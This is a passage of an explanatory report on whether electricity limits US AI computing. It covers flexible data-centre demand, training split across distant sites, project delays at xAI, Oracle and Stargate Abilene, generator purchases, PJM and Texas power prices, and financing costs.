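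Data centres without AI chips have done this at a larger scale. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* describes tests that the company Verrus ran on conventional computing equipment at a 70 MW data centre testbed. Google said in 2026 that it had over 1 GW of demand it could reduce on request, according to TechRadar's *Google, Nvidia, and Emerald AI launch Alliance to advance data centers*.

The problem may also change with scale. The trial clusters ran many small jobs, so the software could pause the least urgent ones. A site that trains one large model does not have that option. Its chips work in step, so slowing some of them makes the rest wait, and the operator has to slow the whole run. Even if all 22 hours of lost computing fell within a single 100-day run, however, the run would take only about 1% longer.

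### Idle chips and early connections

Operators object that idling an AI chip loses far more revenue than it saves in electricity. At 2026 rents, an H100 earns roughly $1,200 to $1,800 for each megawatt-hour it uses, while the electricity costs about $100. *The Good Citizen Paradox*, a newsletter article, estimates that AI computing could on average remain profitable at an electricity price of about $6,350 per megawatt-hour, although the least valuable inference could remain profitable only up to $250. High prices alone will therefore rarely persuade an operator to switch off chips.

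An earlier grid connection is a much stronger incentive. If promising to cut its power use gets a site connected a year sooner, its owner gains over 8,700 hours of computing and gives up the equivalent of 22 hours a year. The Nicholas Institute calls this "speed-to-power" and considers it the strongest reason for data centres to take part. The cuts may also be temporary, because a utility can offer full service once it has upgraded its lines.

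This exchange works only if utilities connect flexible sites sooner. Santa Clara's city-owned utility already offers faster and larger connections to data centres that commit to verified cuts. The federal orders of June 2026 also require six grid operators to address a class of service for such customers (Broadband Breakfast, *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand*, 2026). In September, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA formed an alliance to promote flexible data centres. Parker's *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (2026) presents it as a route to faster connections. Tyler Norris, the Duke study's lead author, now works for Google.

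Utilities also need to know that the cuts will happen. Once a data centre is connected, its owner has the same reason as any operator to keep the chips running on a peak day. A contract would need to set penalties well above the value of the lost computing, or require equipment that lets the utility reduce the supply itself.

### Training one model at many sites

Spare power on a grid is usually scattered, with a few hundred megawatts near one power plant and a few hundred near another. To use it for a single large training run, a developer has to split the run across distant data centres.

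In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which indicates how to change each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) to reduce its errors. In data parallelism, every site holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients and make the same change to every copy. Without this exchange, the sites would end up training different models.

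The exchange takes time for two reasons. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each link can carry only so much data per second:

**time per exchange = network length ÷ signal speed + data sent ÷ bandwidth**

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2030 could use 2 to 45 GW if spread across several sites, but only 2 to 5 GW at a single campus. It found that distance would hardly matter, because the two signal trips needed for each exchange would take only about 110 milliseconds even on an 11,000-kilometre loop around the United States. Bandwidth mattered more, since a single network switch would take about five seconds to send the gradients of a model with 16 trillion parameters. But companies can add switches and fibre, so Epoch AI expected power to run short first.

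### A 10 GW design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a more specific case. It places 23 data centres next to existing gas plants from Illinois to Georgia, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and links them with a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Together, the data centres would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days.

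- At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each.
- Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network.
- Sending 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second.
- The whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, or less than 5% of a step, so it would lengthen the run by less than five days.

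The bandwidth is 30 times that of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, yet the network would cost only about $410 million. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres would cost $90 billion to build and the servers another $150 billion.

The design depends heavily on batch size. If batches are too large, the extra data adds little to what the model learns. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from research on smaller runs, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. With batches of 63 million tokens, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would make the run about 80% longer unless the chips could compute during the exchange. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the signal's travel time alone would still add about 9% to the run's length.

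The design's other weak point is its power supply. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of its potential output because it runs only when local demand peaks. A data centre there would have to use less power at those times, so the design also needs flexible loads. Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants are unlikely to have so much power available for data centres.

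### What developers have done

Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, though the distance between them is unclear. For Gemini 2.5, it split the work among buildings close together. NVIDIA has tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans a network for training across several regions, which would include its Wisconsin site. These examples show that training can be split across sites, but not that anyone has trained a leading model on power from several distant grids.

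Some newer training methods are easier to spread across distant sites. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. The sites can generate these attempts separately, without exchanging gradients at every step. A growing share of training compute goes to this kind of work.

Training on volunteers' computers over the public internet is much harder, because a home connection typically uploads only about 60 megabits a second. Such projects are growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading developers this decade.

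### Why companies still prefer single sites

A single campus is simpler to run than a scattered network. Long-distance links add points of failure, and engineers have to coordinate saving, scheduling and updating the model across many places. Each extra site also needs its own permits, workers and materials, and the fibre may cross several states. A campus can run any training method, but a scattered network would perform worse if a future method required more communication between sites. The developer Crusoe designed a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming that could grow to 10 GW.

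Utilities often prefer smaller sites because they worry about building power lines and plants for a customer that might go bankrupt, and it is easier to find a new customer for 300 MW than for 5 GW. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several sites for training runs above 10 GW. The largest sites in November 2026 were close to one gigawatt, so developers have not yet needed much more power than one location can supply.

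### How long the spare capacity would last

Adding a steady 76 GW would raise the average US load factor from 53% to about 63%. The load factor cannot exceed 100%, and plants need time for maintenance. Larger additions also require more frequent cuts. In the Duke simulation, adding 76 GW requires cuts in 85 hours a year, while adding 215 GW requires them in 1,848 hours, more than a fifth of the year.

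In Smith and colleagues' central projection, the average draw of US data centres rises by about 9 GW a year, so 76 GW would cover more than eight years of growth. But if the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, about 25 GW, and that capacity keeps growing 64% a year, AI would use up the 76 GW in under three years.

Distributed training doesn't add capacity. A developer that links ten one-gigawatt sites can make its largest run about ten times as big, but those sites then have no power left for other work. An even larger run would need more sites, better chips or more time.

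## Project and price records: whether power is the binding limit now

Power shortages have delayed some large US data centres, in one case probably by about two years. But chips and memory are also scarce, and many projects are late for reasons that have little to do with electricity. AI companies could afford several times the usual price for power, so delays hurt them more than high power prices would.

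### A test for a binding limit

An input is a binding limit if having more of it, with everything else unchanged, would raise output. Suppose a company owns chips that need 600 MW but has only 500 MW to run them. Another 100 MW would let it run them all. A further 100 MW would not raise output until the company bought more chips.

Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) expresses this as a minimum:

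**usable capacity = min(power available, power the available chips can use)**

It concludes that the United States is short of power, while China is short of chips because export controls keep out the best chips and chipmaking tools. A fuller version would add finished buildings to the minimum, since chips also need somewhere to run. The binding limit can differ between two sites in the same state and can change within months.

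Project and price records show when a site opened and what its owner paid, but not how much computing would have existed with more power. If a building opens six months late, its chips may have spent those months in use in another building, or the chipmaker may have sold them to someone else. The amount of delayed capacity can therefore overstate the amount of computing lost.

### How many data centres are late

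The most widely quoted count comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy projects. It tracks 777 large data centres announced since 2024, with a total capacity of 190 GW. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late and another 10% quietly moved their opening dates. Sightline blames "power, permitting, and construction constraints", according to OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026).

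In early 2026, Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the data center capacity planned for that year to be late. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* attributes the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. Developers had planned at least 16 GW across 140 projects, but only 5 GW was under construction, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction and that a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. These figures imply that almost 70% of the planned capacity would be late, so Sightline presumably allowed for some construction it had not seen.

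SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, thinks Sightline's count is badly wrong. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. They argue that Sightline counted announcements that were never realistic. For example, one developer announced a 400 MW Texas campus in June 2025 and promised a first phase for early 2026 while still looking for a customer. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months for sites the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented ones.

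SemiAnalysis's satellite images and local filings are better evidence than press releases. But if SemiAnalysis had already assumed slow grid connections, a power shortage could hold back construction all year without changing its forecast.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe three projects that really did fall behind:

| Site | Plan | Outcome | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 100 MW by the end of 2025 | About 25 MW by mid-December, 50 MW in early 2026 | Late equipment, slow installation of cooling |
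| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | First deliveries by mid-2025 | Slipped towards the end of 2025 or later | Permits, weather, a redesign for NVIDIA's GB200 chips |
| Oracle, Doña Ana County, New Mexico | First half of 2027 | 2029, on SemiAnalysis's estimate | Air permits, no gas pipeline |

Only the New Mexico project is late mainly because of power. Oracle planned to run the campus on two gas plants of its own, but state regulators found that both could emit too much for the simpler permits the developer wanted. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas. The state had already refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and in May FERC opened a full review that required a study of other routes. The pipeline company said under oath that no other route was viable. Oracle still told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of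 2027.

### Chips without power and power without chips

Some companies have said that they lack power. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was more accurately described as short of power than short of GPUs, as ruima recounts in *AI's bottleneck is power*. Without connected, ready buildings, which Nadella called "warm shells", the chips would sit idle. By the test above, power and buildings were Microsoft's binding limits then.

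Chips can also delay a data center. Core Scientific had to change the design of its Denton site because NVIDIA had changed the GB200. In China, the chip shortage is much broader. Hazy Research wrote in November 2025 that the country could keep adding power plants, but that Huawei, its main AI chipmaker, would produce only a few hundred thousand advanced chips that year.

More recent statements cite both power and chips as limits. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October 2026, says the company has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That means customers want more computing than Anthropic has, whatever the cause. The risks listed in the prospectus include late power connections and shortages of chips and equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic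 commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* names processing power, memory and energy as the company's biggest hurdles. The IEA expects a lasting shortage of memory chips, which would also limit computing.

Rents for older H100 chips rose in 2026, which also suggests that new chips are scarce. Operators with plenty of new chips but too little power would be replacing their H100s. This evidence is indirect, since some owners may keep old chips because replacements cost too much.

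Anthropic has avoided some of the wait by renting computing capacity that already has power. Between May and October 2026, it signed agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a shortage in late 2026 may come from orders that were too small in 2025.

### xAI in Memphis

xAI's first Memphis site is the best-known case of a company using money to get around a power shortage. Ostrovsky says xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, explain how. Instead of waiting for the grid, xAI rented 16 MW gas turbines that fit on ordinary trucks, along with 34 truck-mounted systems built around gas engines. A buyer of new turbines of this type would have waited 12 to 36 months, but crews can install them within weeks. By the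 end of 2025 xAI had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centres.

The turbines reportedly had no pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for TIME magazine, which found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that aggravates respiratory diseases, spiked in neighbourhoods near the site after the turbines arrived.

xAI put the power plant for its next expansion just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where it expected to get permits sooner. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued, alleging that the company was running 27 turbines there without an air permit. Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO filing reveals nearly $3 billion investment in gas turbines* reports that xAI added 19 more between late March and early May. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* says the EPA had already found that xAI was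 running turbines in violation of federal law. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, warns in its prospectus that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business.

At the first site, extra power let xAI run its chips much sooner, so power was the binding limit there, and xAI removed that limit by paying for more power. But a company that starts its turbines before the permits are settled could later lose that power in court.

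### Stargate at Abilene

Stargate is a $500 billion programme of data centres for OpenAI, and its main site is at Abilene, Texas. Heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that the original plan was for 1.2 GW, to be completed in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) reconstructs what happened from satellite images, filings and company statements.

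| Date | Computing equipment in operation | State of the power supply |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 103 MW | 200 MW substation working, five gas turbines in place |
| December 2025 | 206 MW | 1 GW substation close to completion by mid-January |
| May 2026 | 412 MW | On-site gas plant looked complete in March |
| September 2026 | 618 MW | 1 GW substation looked complete in July |
| November 2026 | 824 MW | – |

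Including cooling, the final figure is close to the planned 1.2 GW, but it is an inference. Oracle confirmed 618 MW in September, and Epoch AI assumed that the final two buildings would take as long to fit out as earlier ones had.

Power does not seem to have been the main obstacle at Abilene. In late March the gas plant and the third and fourth buildings looked finished in satellite images, but Epoch AI estimates that the buildings didn't start operating until late May. Installing and testing the chips probably took much of that time, although the images can't rule out a fault in the power plant. Such estimates can also be far off. Epoch AI at first put the whole site at 0.6 GW in April, then halved the figure after Oracle posted that only 200 MW of computing was running.

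OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand the site. In 2025 Oracle intended to add 600 MW, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to reach 2.1 GW but moved that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site. A list of cancelled projects might include the expansion, even though the power will probably still be used for AI.

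### Buying generators in 2026

Other AI companies now buy their own gas generation too:

- SpaceX's prospectus lists $2.8 billion of gas turbines for xAI over three years, including a $2 billion agreement for mobile turbines that it signed on 30 April.
- Crusoe, which is developing Abilene, acquired 29 turbines of 34 MW each, or 986 MW in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*.
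- Anthropic agreed in late September to pay about $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of generators. Reuters' *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* attributes this to the Financial Times and says that neither Anthropic nor the supplier, OnePWR Solutions, responded to requests for comment.

SpaceX disclosed its spending in a legal filing, so that figure is much more reliable than the one for Anthropic. If the report on Anthropic's deal is right, the company took over orders that OnePWR had placed with Caterpillar about two years earlier and could not finance alone. The price works out at $2,000 per kilowatt. Pandey and colleagues give $1,700 to $2,000 for a complete installation of gas engines at the end of 2025, so Anthropic does not seem to have paid much extra to avoid the wait for a new order. The deal also covers engineering and construction, but it is unclear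 how much of that work the price includes.

### One gigawatt at two electricity prices

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power will add months to construction, but not years. AI chips cost roughly ten times as much as the power for them, so a company that can afford the chips can also outbid other buyers of electricity and generators. It can also choose equipment that an ordinary utility would reject as too expensive, such as small turbines based on jet engines. These can cost over 50% more than large efficient plants, but they take 18 to 24 months from order to operation instead of 36 to 48. Epoch AI expects these turbines, solar power and flexible demand to cover about 100 GW of US demand by 2030. Its researchers had been less optimistic earlier in 2025, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported.

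A data centre that draws a steady gigawatt, or 8.76 TWh a year, provides a simple check on the argument. The table uses EPRI's figure of $37 billion for the whole site, with half of it for chips. It assumes chips last five years and everything else lasts ten, and excludes interest and staff costs.

| Yearly cost | Electricity at 5 cents per kWh | Electricity at 15 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.44 billion | $1.31 billion |
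| Chips | $3.70 billion | $3.70 billion |
| Buildings and other equipment | $1.85 billion | $1.85 billion |
| Total | $5.99 billion | $6.86 billion |
| Electricity's share | 7% | 19% |

At 5 cents, the chips cost 8.4 times as much as the electricity, not far from Epoch AI's ratio. At 15 cents, the ratio falls to 2.8, but the total cost rises by only 15%. The chips' share may also have grown since EPRI made its estimate. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* reports that chips account for $47 billion of a projected $71 billion at a West Virginia campus where Anthropic is renting capacity. The rest includes a power plant.

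Delay costs far more than expensive electricity. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, or $0.8 billion to $1 billion a month. Tripling the electricity price adds $0.88 billion a year. If a company paid triple for a year to open about one month sooner, the extra month's revenue would therefore roughly cover the added electricity cost, though its profit would not quite. Buying a gigawatt of generators at $2,000 per kilowatt adds about 5% to the cost of the site.

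### Queues that money cannot shorten

When one AI company outbids another for a turbine, the supply of turbines doesn't grow, so AI's total computing stays the same. It rises only if the outbid buyer is a utility or a factory, and then other electricity users have less power. Manufacturers can expand production, but their large turbines are mostly sold out for years.

Some developers got ahead by ordering early. Argus reports that Joulent, which is developing a large project in west Texas, secured turbines and high-voltage equipment years before it had customers, and that this helped it win a deal with Chevron and Microsoft. A richer rival could perhaps have bought Joulent's place in the queue, but could not have had its own turbines made sooner.

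Permits are even harder to secure with money, as Oracle found in New Mexico, where it could pay for fuel cells but not for a pipeline route that the state had refused. If SemiAnalysis's date is right, that 2.2 GW project will be about two years late, much longer than Epoch AI's "months". CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* identifies electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing and describes a severe near-term shortage.

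Epoch AI's argument holds up better for the industry as a whole than for individual projects. A company with dozens of possible sites can move its chips to one that has power, as OpenAI did when it dropped the Abilene expansion. Moving becomes harder if many sites face the same shortage at once.

### Electricity prices in PJM and Texas

If power is scarce, its price should rise, and it has risen in the area PJM serves. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. For the year starting in June 2024, the price was about $29 per megawatt per day. For the year starting in June 2027, it is $333.44, the maximum the rules allowed, according to the online wiki *Physical layer*. That price understates the shortage because the rules kept it from going higher.

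At $333.44 per megawatt per day, a gigawatt data centre would pay about $122 million a year, or 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is a small expense for an AI company. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak would see its monthly share rise from under $3 to about $30 if its supplier passed on the full cost. This helps explain why a bipartisan group of governors urged PJM in April 2026 to protect households from the cost of data centres.

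Observers disagree about how much of the increase data centres caused. *Physical layer* reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes roughly $21 billion of capacity costs over three auctions to data centres. Much of that sum reflects forecast growth, so customers are paying for some demand that has not yet arrived. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices in the region were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that the monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of the rise. On that estimate, data centres raised prices by at most 19%. Some industry observers blame PJM's forecasts more than the data centres.

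S&P Global (2026) relays forecasts that data centres' demand would grow by about 3.6 GW in each of Virginia and Texas in 2026, reaching 16.6 GW in Virginia (up 28%) and 13.5 GW in Texas (up 36%). Yet electricity prices in Texas rose only in line with the national average. Texas has no auction like PJM's, and plants there earn their money mainly by selling electricity, so forecasts have less influence on what customers pay. New plants can also connect sooner. Peak solar supply to the Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress. Market rules are probably not the whole explanation, because PJM also has fast-growing data centres in other states, notably Ohio.

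A new data centre in Texas may be unable to get power even when prices are moderate. Pandey and colleagues found that developers there were requesting tens of gigawatts every month in 2025, while little more than one gigawatt had won approval in a year. The shortage therefore shows up as a long queue for approval instead of a high price. In both regions, AI companies would pay far more than the market charges, so prices are a poor measure of how badly they need power.

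Claims about household bills often confuse wholesale and retail prices. Willison (2026), in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, quotes a Bloomberg finding that wholesale power near data centres cost as much as 267% more than five years before. That is the most extreme case, and it is measured from 2020, when the pandemic had pushed prices down. On retail prices, Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which states with faster demand growth tended to have lower average prices, probably because utilities could spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. Virginia's prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) also rejects the idea that data centres inevitably raise bills. However, the retail evidence mostly predates the highest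 PJM auction prices.

Some AI companies have offered to pay more. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to offset their effect on electricity prices. In *Covering electricity price increases*, the company also asked for faster permits and grid connections, which would be worth much more to it than cheap electricity.

### Money as a rival limit

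The largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its second-quarter revenue rate of about $46 billion a year. If its sales stopped growing, Anthropic would run short of money before power.

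Borrowing is also getting more expensive. Meta sold $12.55 billion of bonds for a data centre in west Texas at 7.5% interest, half a percentage point more than for a similar project in Louisiana, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI fight for compute*. On a $37 billion site financed entirely with debt, an extra half point costs $185 million a year, the same as a 2.1-cent rise in the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. That is more than the whole capacity charge in PJM. But investors bought Meta's bonds, so financing was not yet the company's binding limit.
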